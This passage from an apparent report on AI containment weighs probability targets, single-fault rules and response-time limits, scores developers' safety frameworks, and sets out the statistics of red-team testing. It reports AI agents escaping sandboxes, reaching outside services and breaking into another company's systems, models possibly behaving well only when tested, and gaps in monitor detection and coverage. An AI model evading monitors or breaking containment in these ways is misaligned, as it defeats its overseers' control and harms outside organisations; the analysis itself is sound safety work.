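Adding a third barrier of the same quality hardly helps. With *p* = 0.022 and a beta of 10%, the chance that all three fail separately is below one in 100,000, but the shared term is still 0.0022, more than four times the target for the whole system. The model overstates the risk here, because a fault that defeats two barriers may not defeat a third. Even so, a developer that lists five barriers has to say what they have in common for the count to be informative.

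The figure of 10% is plausible for industrial equipment and may be low. A checklist in IEC 61508 yields 0.5–5% for the electronics that make the decision, and 1–10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on it. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. Field data give higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found common-cause shares of 11–20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5–7% in the industry's data handbook. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic. The installations also differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment.

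All these values are for groups of similar devices, such as several gas detectors on one platform. A sandbox and a network perimeter work in different ways, which should reduce the share. But Rausand and Lundteigen list the same software, maintenance staff, procedures and location among the features that let one cause affect several devices, and two barriers in one cluster could easily have all four in common. None of these sources has comparable field data for AI containment, so a developer that enters 10%, or 2%, should label the figure as a guess.

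The calculation is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. If each barrier already fails once in 100 attempts, the pair meets the target as long as beta is at most about 4%. The developer might achieve this by giving the sandbox and the perimeter separate administrators, login systems and configuration tools, which may well be cheaper than halving both failure rates. Using different software for each also reduces beta, though Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid this because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance mistakes.

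Two barriers can fail together even if they share no component, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose that 19 of the year's 20 attempts have no chance of success, and the other comes from an unusually capable copy of M that has a 44% chance of defeating each barrier. Averaged over all attempts, each barrier still fails with probability 0.022. But the capable copy defeats both with probability 0.44² ≈ 0.19, so the developer should expect a breach about every five years. The developer can't see this from each barrier's average failure rate, and has to measure how often the second barrier fails in attempts that have already defeated the first.

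### Targets without a probability

Nuclear engineers use a rule, the single-failure criterion, that avoids this kind of estimate. It requires a safety system to still work after any one fault. For example, Criterion 17 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, part of the US design rules for nuclear plants, requires the on-site power supply to perform its safety functions "assuming a single failure". The plant also needs a connection to off-site power, and each supply must be sufficient when the other is not working.

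For cluster A, the equivalent rule is that no single fault may lead to a breach. The developer lists every component, assumes each in turn has failed in the worst way, and checks whether the boundary still holds. The list must include configuration rules, administrator accounts and shared services as well as machines. If one account can change both the sandbox and the perimeter, the design fails the test, however carefully the company guards that account. The developer would have to require two people to approve such a change, or split the account. An assessor can repeat this analysis without agreeing with the developer on any probability.

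The criterion ignores combinations of two faults, even likely ones, and treats a fault that happens weekly the same as one that may never happen. US regulators have looked for ways to take likelihood into account. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005) discusses several options that the regulator's staff had developed.

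IEC 61511 combines a probability with a minimum number of faults that the hardware must tolerate. The minimum is one fault at SIL 3 and two at SIL 4. At SIL 2 it is one if demands come more than once a year, and otherwise none. RAND similarly calls for two, four and eight independent security layers at its upper levels. But counting hardware can be misleading when the threat is a software flaw. Two servers running the same sandbox program can survive a broken disk, but one flaw in the program defeats both.

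The other common target without a probability is a time limit. Process engineers speak of the "process safety time", the time between a failure and the accident that it would cause if nobody intervened. The protection has to detect the problem and bring the plant to a safe state within it. For containment, the equivalent condition is

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time the model needs to complete the breach.

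Suppose that M, once out of its sandbox, would need at least 20 minutes to get through the perimeter. A shutdown that takes 35 seconds, the limit OpenAI has set for its Control Room, would easily be fast enough. But if raising an alert took half an hour and staff needed another half hour to decide, the response could come too late. The developer would then have to let the monitor stop M automatically, or slow M down.

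Slowing an attacker down is particularly useful against theft of the weights. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up one terabyte. Copying it through a connection that physically can't carry more than one megabyte per second would take nearly twelve days. The developer can calculate that time without knowing the thief's skill, as long as there is no other way out and the thief can't compress the weights much. A network attack on an outside computer needs far less data, so the same limit gives little protection against it.

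Faster automatic shutdown brings more false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway whose signalling system stops without cause. Until staff regain an overview, they direct the trains by hand and are more likely to send two into the same section. If a monitor stops research runs every day for no reason, staff will come under similar pressure to bypass it. A time limit for shutdown should therefore come with a limit on false alarms.

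Time limits also go out of date. The next version of M might need two minutes where this one needs 20, so the developer has to measure the time again whenever it measures M's skill.

### Whether a probability means anything against an attacker

Many security specialists would object to the 0.0005 figure itself, because an attacker, unlike pressure in a tank, searches for weaknesses. Once the attacker finds a flaw, it can exploit it repeatedly, and the failure probability per attempt may rise from almost zero to almost one within an afternoon. On this view, a long record of failed attempts is mainly evidence that nobody has found a flaw yet.

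New models make the problem worse, because a record from earlier, weaker models is poor evidence of how often the same containment will fail against M. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. AI developers have to prepare for abilities that have not yet appeared, and for models that might hide what they can do.

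Established practice gives the critics some support. According to its scope, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 sets requirements for malevolent action only in the initial analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and The 61508 Association expects the new one in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The US rule on armed attacks against nuclear plants also describes an attacker but gives no failure probability. Campos and colleagues argue for quantified thresholds but concede in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging".

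The objection is right about probabilities based only on past frequencies. But the developer still has to decide whether to run M on cluster A, and if it does, it accepts some risk of a breach whether or not it writes the risk down. The invented 0.0005 is best understood as a statement of how confident the developer needs to be, given a named attacker and a limit on M's skill. The limit matters because a probability for "any future model" would be worthless. There are several ways to make the figure better reflect what the developer knows, but each leaves some uncertainty unresolved.

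The developer can replace single figures with ranges. Suppose it believes that each barrier fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02, and that common causes account for 5–20% of failures. The expected time between breaches is then between about 12 and 1,000 years. The tolerable level of 100 years falls within that range, so the evidence does not show that the system meets the target. A single best guess could have hidden this. But the ends of the range are also judgements, and an unforeseen kind of attack may put the true figure outside it. A wide range also leaves the decision open unless the developer has agreed beforehand to use the most pessimistic figure.

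A safety margin is a way to commit to that. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins in thresholds because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If the developer aimed for a combined failure probability ten times lower than necessary, 0.00005, then with a beta of 10% each barrier's own failure probability would have to be about 0.0005. This helps if M is somewhat more capable than its tests suggest. It doesn't help if M finds a connection that the developer forgot to list, because strengthening the known barriers doesn't block a path around them. Nobody can say whether a factor of ten is enough, because engineers normally base such factors on how wrong past estimates were, and AI developers have few past estimates to check.

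Where data are missing, developers can ask experts. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. In their example, experts are asked which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large US company by ten percentage points. The answer would connect a test score to a real danger, which most benchmarks don't do. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and RAND found that they disagreed about the upper levels of its security scale for model weights. Breaches are too rare to show which experts predict them well, but a developer could have the experts forecast the results of its next red-team exercises and give more weight to those who do well.

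The remaining option is to use ordinal levels, which rank protection without measuring it. Campos and colleagues allow security levels as control thresholds for containment where a continuous measure is not possible, provided outsiders audit them. A level such as RAND's SL3 is easier to check than a probability and harder to manipulate with convenient assumptions. But a developer can't add or multiply levels to work out whether two SL3 barriers amount to SL4, or how much worse SL3 becomes when the number of attempts doubles. In the fictional example with Cybench, SL3 is supposed to keep the risk below 1% a year, and only a probability estimate can justify that claim. Using levels therefore leaves the difficult judgement to whoever decides which level is enough.

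The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published a comparison of four industries that use risk assessment alongside rules such as the single-failure criterion, not in place of them. The same combination makes sense for containment because the two kinds of target fail in different ways. A probability estimate can be badly wrong when the attacker is new, but the single-fault rule doesn't depend on that estimate. The rule doesn't cover a skilled attacker who defeats two sound barriers in a row, a case the estimate can at least include.

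For cluster A, the developer could then complete the last line of its claim. One breach in 100 years corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% over the six months the claim covers.

> **Target:** the probability of at least one breach during this exposure is below 0.5%. No single fault in a machine, program, configuration rule, account or shared service leads to a breach. If M leaves its sandbox, the cluster stops it automatically within ten minutes.

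The ten minutes are half of the 20 that M would need to get through the perimeter. An assessor can time the shutdown and check the single-fault rule one component at a time. The 0.5% is much harder to confirm, since confirming it by testing alone would take thousands of serious attempts without a breach. The figure also leaves out the chance that the developer's reasoning is wrong.

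## Judging the targets AI developers have published

The finished claim about cluster A contains a probability, a rule about single faults and a time limit. SaferAI scored real developers' safety frameworks and found much looser commitments. Stelling and colleagues assessed every company that had kept its promise from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

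### How twelve companies scored on containment

Each of the study's 65 criteria has a checklist. A researcher compared each checklist with the text of the framework and gave a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores. A bare mention earns 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earns 50%. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The study gives quotations and reasons for its scores, so readers can check them.

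Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were likely because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of knowledge.

Five of the criteria relate directly to containment of the weights. Two concern the control threshold, which the company should set for every capability threshold, in words and in numbers. The other three are the questions about definition, proof and outside verification. The table shows seven of the companies. Its last column combines definition and proof, weighted at 60% and 40%.

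| Company | Threshold in words | Threshold in numbers | Measures defined | Proof that they suffice | Outside verification | Combined score for measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 90% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
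| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% |

None of the other five companies had a combined score above 30%, and Naver and xAI scored 0%. xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Few of the twelve companies are precise about the security of model weights, although METR surveyed the same companies in December 2025 and found that eleven of their policies covered it.

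The companies with the clearest thresholds mostly don't have the clearest measures. Amazon spent nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and named the encryption standards it uses, but scored only 50% on its thresholds. Google DeepMind and Meta had clearer thresholds than measures. No company scored 75% or more on both. OpenAI described its measures for models at its "High" capability level in some detail, but declined to state what would count as sufficient containment.

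G42's 90% was the highest score for a threshold expressed in words. Its framework says it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights. That sentence specifies the attacker and the loss but gives no time period, and "highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. Readers can judge the quotation for themselves, but a second opinion on this score would be useful.

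On a strict reading, none of the twelve companies had published a numerical target for containment, so the scores for numerical thresholds are misleadingly high. Google DeepMind earned its 50% by tying its capability levels to RAND's security levels, which rank attackers but give no failure rate. Anthropic's 10% is the score for a bare mention.

Amazon scored highest for proof, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 25% because they test theirs. To score above 50%, a company had to show, before a model crossed the capability threshold, that the planned measures would be enough, and no company did.

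A company's score for outside verification replaces its combined score if it is higher, but this rule didn't change any results. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest verification scores, at 25% each. Anthropic planned independent audits but didn't make them mandatory. OpenAI required independent security audits at its "High" level but gave no details for the "Critical" level above it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may protect its weights better than its published documents suggest. A company may also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. Meta's 10% is therefore weak evidence that its weights are easy to steal, and better evidence that outsiders had little to hold Meta to.

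### What has changed since the study

The scores apply to particular versions of the frameworks, which companies revise. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which scored 50% on pausing, among the four best frameworks. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment closed, and Stelling and colleagues note that it moved away from unilateral commitments to pause. The change matters for containment because a control threshold has little force if nothing happens when the developer misses it.

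The scores for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are also based on 2025 documents. METR's survey lists version 3.0 for Google DeepMind. Before citing Amazon's 74% as current, a reader would need to compare the company's present wording with the passages SaferAI scored.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the High level must have these safeguards before release, and appropriate security controls during development. A model at the Critical level must also have the safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends what is sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules and keeps the *Preparedness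 Framework* as the foundation.

The missing definition for the Critical level soon became a practical problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in cyber offence. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI was by then writing stricter requirements for its research systems, partly because of the July breakout. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. The July breakout would probably have caused some of this delay anyway. Still, a company that had defined and built its Critical-level containment in advance would have had less to do once it could not rule out that a model had reached that level.

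### Three targets from August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets the company's two 30-minute limits, one for raising an alert and one for pausing the activity unless staff can show that the alert is false. A third target covers the network controls, which OpenAI has designed so that compromising a single workload or supporting service does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. All three targets are much easier to check than "sufficiently minimize".

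An assessor who could read OpenAI's logs could measure the time to an alert exactly. But that time is counted from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the activity began. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity. OpenAI had not yet announced the target, but the target would not have helped, because an alert half an hour after the review found the case would have met it.

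The run that OpenAI was slow to end was the new system's first public test. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The alert came about 15 minutes later, well within the limit even when measured from the breach.

OpenAI has also replayed its records of the July breakout with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company did this reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation. The test is also fairly easy, because OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to the same incident. In July, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not switched on for the evaluation, and a limit on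 response time would not reveal that kind of failure.

In September, the pause went much worse than the alert. A reviewer started work three minutes after the detection, but staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. According to OpenAI, as quoted by NDTV, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. If the 30-minute limit applied, OpenAI took more than four times as long as allowed.

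The time limit applies only to alerts of the highest priority, so whether it applied here depends on how severe the monitoring system rated the breach, which is a weakness in the target. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and that the system had not given all of them the expected severity. In some cases, OpenAI's process had treated the attempt to get out as a failure because the agent didn't find the information it wanted, although requests had already gone to outside services. The definition of a breach for cluster A avoids this mistake because it counts any traffic to an unlisted address, whether or not M gets anything useful back.

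OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, deals with the last part of the delay. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the stopping mechanism in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs is scattered and changes often. The 35 seconds come from a cache that helps the system handle many permission requests. An assessor could therefore inspect the cache settings as well as time some stops.

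An assessor could check the commitment about single compromises without timing anything. With OpenAI's permission, the assessor would take control of one workload or one supporting service and try to get out. One success would show that the commitment is false. Showing that it is true is harder, because the assessor would have to examine every service on a complete list.

The wording also leaves a gap for configuration mistakes, such as the one that caused the September breach, because a "compromise" normally means that an attacker has taken control of something. OpenAI could argue that its commitment held, since no workload or service had to be compromised first. The design would have failed under the rule for cluster A, which includes configuration faults. OpenAI has since adopted that stricter rule for at least this route, by adding blocking controls at two independent levels, either of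 which should be enough to prevent this kind of access.

### The missing numbers

The most important missing figure is the detection rate, the share of real breaches that the monitoring system detects. Without it, good response times can be misleading. Suppose the system detects 80% of breaches and staff pause 90% of those in time. OpenAI could then report that it met its pause target 90% of the time, even though 28% of all breaches continued past the time limit.

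OpenAI already collects data that could help estimate this rate. Its first layer of monitoring is a set of probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic not flagged this way, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

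Suppose that in one month the probes flag 90 cases that turn out to be real and the random sample contains another two. The sample is a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, so the best estimate is that the probes missed 40 cases. Their detection rate is then 90 out of 130, or about 69%. Even if the sample had contained no real cases, the probes could have missed some. With 58 missed cases there is about a 5% chance that all of them fall outside the sample (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the detection rate could still be as low as 61%. The method also leaves out any breach that the reviewing model fails to recognise.

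OpenAI's August post doesn't include a tolerated breach rate either. Mediafax reports that the company has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Few people would call that acceptable, but OpenAI hasn't published a limit to judge it against. OpenAI also "aims" to meet the alert limit and teams are "expected" to pause, so it's unclear how many missed deadlines would count as missing the target. For Control Room, CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has stopped jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

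Outsiders also lack a figure for monitoring coverage. In August OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, used tools. For Astra it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and "most workloads" for models it judged more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The two descriptions use different models as thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether coverage of the models in between grew or shrank. The percentage of all runs monitored would settle this. OpenAI has a reason to leave some activity unmonitored, since it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing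 power of the activity it covers.

With invented figures, a more complete version of the two time limits could read as follows:

> An assessor triggers harmless test breaches at random times in any research job that uses tools. The monitoring system raises an alert for at least 95% of them within 30 minutes of the start of the breach. In at least 99% of those cases, the job stops within a further 30 minutes. At most one stop in ten follows a false alert.

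The developer could then meet its target even if about 6% of test breaches continued for more than an hour. That may be too many, but people could debate a specific number. The developer would have to state separately how many real breaches it tolerates.

The next table applies the same approach to the main published commitments. The entries for Google DeepMind, G42 and Amazon refer to their 2025 frameworks.

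| Promise | What an assessor could measure | Published evidence | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern | Minutes from start of breach to surfacing, and from surfacing to alert | About 15 minutes from breach to detection in September; about 30 minutes from escape to alert in the July replay | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Minutes from alert to pause; share of alerts that meet the limit | One run that continued for about two and a half hours | OpenAI |
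| OpenAI: no single compromise opens the way to the internet | Number of components whose takeover is enough to get out | Description of the design and of attacks by OpenAI's own models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: no further output 35 seconds after a stop instruction | Seconds from instruction to last output | Description of the mechanism | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind: security at a RAND level matched to the model's capability | Share of attacks that fail when a team has the resources of that level's attackers | Reasons for the choice of levels; a commitment to testing | No outside check described |
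| G42: theft of the weights "highly unlikely" | Probability of theft per year | List of security measures | Yearly outside audits promised, for compliance with the framework |
| Amazon: listed encryption and security measures | Whether each measure works as described, and which attackers it stops | Mathematical verification of some measures | No outside check of sufficiency described |

OpenAI's promises are the easiest to measure, although SaferAI gave the company one of the two lowest scores for containment thresholds expressed in words. This is partly because OpenAI made the promises after the study and outside its Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. California's SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, so it is doubtful whether missing a target would count as a violation until the developer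 writes that target into its framework.

### Publishing targets without helping attackers

Developers can fairly object that publishing detailed targets would help the people those targets are meant to stop. A thief who knows which services share a login knows where to start, and one who knows that staff need half an hour to respond can plan around that delay. The model may also learn from what the developer publishes. OpenAI's models search a large store of cached web pages during training, and that store could end up including a detailed public description of the monitors.

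Some details are more useful to an attacker than others. Neither an overall failure probability nor a tolerated number of breaches per year shows where the weak point is. Response times are more sensitive, but OpenAI has already published its own. The evidence behind the figures most needs protection, such as network diagrams, the patterns that set off an alert and the results of failed tests.

The developer can give that material to an independent assessor in confidence, whether the assessor visits or works inside the company. The public US rule on nuclear security similarly omits the size of the assault force that plants must be able to defend against.

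SaferAI's scoring allows for confidential details, yet no company scored above 25% on outside verification, so the need for secrecy can't fully explain the low scores. A company that has to keep a network diagram from the public can still publish a commitment to show it to an auditor.

A confidential check helps the public only if the assessor can publish an honest conclusion. All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The scope of the review also matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that staff had followed the containment policy without establishing whether anyone could steal the weights.

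## Testing whether the target is met

The most direct way to check whether cluster A meets its target is to attack the containment repeatedly and count the breaches. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.0005 per serious attempt, which the imaginary developer derived from the amount of harm it will tolerate. A short formula gives the number of attempts needed, but it relies on assumptions that an intelligent attacker tends to violate.

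### How many attempts without a breach

Suppose containment fails with probability *p* on every attempt, and no attempt influences the next. The chance that it holds *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants a series long enough that a system with an unacceptable *p* would probably have failed at least once. For a confidence *C*, such as 95%, it sets

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

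For *p* = 0.0005 and *C* = 0.95, *n* is 5,990. At 95% confidence, 3/*p* is a good approximation of *n*. If a breach occurs during the test, the developer needs a longer series to support the same target.

| Breaches during the test | Attempts for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,600 | 5,990 | about 9,200 |
| 1 | about 7,800 | about 9,500 | about 13,300 |
| 2 | about 10,600 | about 12,600 | about 16,800 |

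Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability of exactly 0.0005 would get through 5,990 attempts without a breach one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that cluster A meets its target, because that probability also depends on how good the containment looked before the test.

At the assumed rate of 20 serious attempts a year, 5,990 attempts would occur over about 300 years. If a skilled tester needed one working day for each, the test would take about 24 person-years.

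Ordinary operation is a poor substitute for testing. Cluster A might complete 200,000 training runs in six months without a breach, but if only ten of them included a serious attempt to break containment, the record amounts to ten trials. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a breach show only that the probability of failure per serious attempt is below 26%.

The developer also has to decide in advance how many breaches it will allow. Suppose it plans 5,990 attempts, sees one breach, and continues to 9,500 because the table lists one breach as allowable at that length. A system exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing by luck from 5% to about 7.6%, and every further extension raises it again.

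One failure in 9,500 demands may be acceptable for a valve. But M could repeat a successful attack the next day, so the developer has to repair the flaw. The results of the 9,500 attempts then describe the system as it was before the repair.

### Conditions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and match real conditions, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the testers notice every breach.

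Repairs violate the assumption that the system doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero after each change to cluster A, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect the boundary.

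Matching real conditions is difficult even without an attacker. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, so the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A test on a copy of cluster A that lacks the store of web pages is therefore weak evidence about the real cluster, where M can send requests to that store.

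If the perimeter recorder misses one breach in five, the developer needs about 7,490 clean attempts instead of 5,990. Some breaches may also be logged as harmless, as some of OpenAI's were.

### Testing one barrier at a time

The developer needs far fewer attempts if it tests the sandbox and the perimeter separately. If M has at most a 0.022 chance of leaving the sandbox, and at most a 0.022 chance of then getting through the perimeter, its chance of doing both is below 0.0005. To be 95% confident in the two limits together, the developer can aim for 97.5% confidence in each. That takes 166 clean attempts per barrier, or 332 in all.

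The perimeter trials have to start from where M would be after a real escape, with any passwords and knowledge it had gained along the way. They also have to use the kind of attacker that would escape, because 166 failures by ordinary copies of M are not evidence of how an unusually capable copy would do. It is safest to test both barriers with the strongest available attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing each control separately locates weaknesses more precisely and reveals problems earlier. But only a test of the whole cluster can reveal faults in the connections between barriers.

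### How far reliability testing can go

Software engineers debated these limits long before AI containment, usually citing the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when software has run for a time *t* without failing. They concluded that it has an even chance of failing within another period of length *t*. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to expect, with even odds, another billion. By the same reasoning, a year without a breach on cluster A gives only an even chance of a second year without one, unless the developer has other grounds for confidence.

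NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

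Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Engineers can extrapolate from the faults they have already removed, but the remaining faults are those that appear least often. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military command system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli applied such an extrapolation to six experimental programs and estimated that just finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

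Cluster A's target is far more modest. It is less strict than even one failure in 10,000 demands, the best figure that British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. Many readers took that figure, or one in 100,000, as a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading of their work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They think the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Cheap computing has moved the limit, and the remaining doubt is increasingly about whether the test equipment works and classifies each result correctly.

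Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can be enough even for a one-in-a-billion target. They warn, however, that slow systems usually take longer to process each input and that someone must also check each answer. Containment seems to meet the first condition, since serious attempts on cluster A are similarly rare, but it may not meet the second, since a serious attempt by M could take days.

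Running this many trials would therefore be very expensive for cluster A, but possible. It is harder to ensure that the trials meet the formula's assumptions.

### Why an attacker upsets the conditions

A red team chooses its attacks, so its success rate may be much higher than M's would be in ordinary training if it picks the most promising ones, or much lower if it overlooks a whole type of attack. For cluster A, for example, thousands of failed attacks through the software packages put no upper limit on the chance of a breach through the page store. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when the success rate of attacks counts as a measurement, and cite Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach".

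Attacks also resemble one another. Testers often produce many versions of one idea, and if the first version fails, the others probably will too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If the attempts come in families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the tester divides the number of attempts by

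1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With families of 25 attempts and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 5,990 attempts then count as about 1,760 independent ones, enough to support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.0017, which is more than three times the target. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less informative.

Unlike a valve, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching. If the model makes no serious attempt to break containment during tests, the trials measure its restraint and leave the containment untested. The tester has to confirm from the model's actions that it really tried.

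Finally, the developer will replace M with a stronger model. Suppose one generously treats the earlier models and the new one as draws from one population. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula under which an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing *n* successes in *n* cases, should expect the next success with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If eight models had all been contained, the probability of containing the ninth would be 90%. But a ninth model with much greater hacking skill doesn't belong to that population, so even 90% is too optimistic.

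### What a clean red-team result is worth

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint about harmful answers from AI models, not containment, but its mathematics is elementary and applies equally to breaches. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, applies the trial formula to eight public test sets. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean results, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Seven of the eight sets are big enough for the 1% rate, but none is big enough for 0.1%, because the largest has 2,100 prompts.

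Kaur also measures evidence by how much more likely a clean result is from an acceptable system than from an unacceptable one. The 5,990 clean attempts look less impressive on this measure, because they are only about 4.5 times as likely if cluster A's failure probability is 0.00025 as they are if it is 0.0005. Repetition helps even less when failures are very rare. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure are less than twice as likely from a system that fails half as often. In such cases, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

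A skilled red team can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose it would find a breach in 90% of its campaigns against inadequate containment and in 10% of those against adequate containment. One clean campaign then raises the odds that the containment is adequate ninefold. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to match that for a harm rate of one in 1,000. Kaur uses these percentages as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

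A high success rate is not enough to make a red team informative. If the team succeeded 90% of the time against inadequate containment and 85% against adequate containment, five clean campaigns would be weaker evidence of adequate containment than the single one above. This could easily happen if the team counted every escape from the sandbox as a success, because it would then often succeed against clusters whose perimeter was sound.

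The developer can estimate the 90% with a control. Kaur suggests trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. For containment, the developer can similarly plant realistic flaws in copies of cluster A and measure how often the red team finds them without being told where they are. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the result is probably an upper limit. The 10% is harder to estimate, because that requires a cluster already known to be adequate.

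If an expert makes a hundred probes, each guided by the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting each probe separately is the most tempting error. A new trial has to start from scratch, with another operator or at least no memory of the previous attempt. A report of 6,000 blocked attacks may therefore mean that 60 campaigns were blocked, which would support a probability of containment failure below about 5% per campaign. A campaign is the closest match to the "serious attempt" in cluster A's target.

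### Mock assaults and timed break-ins

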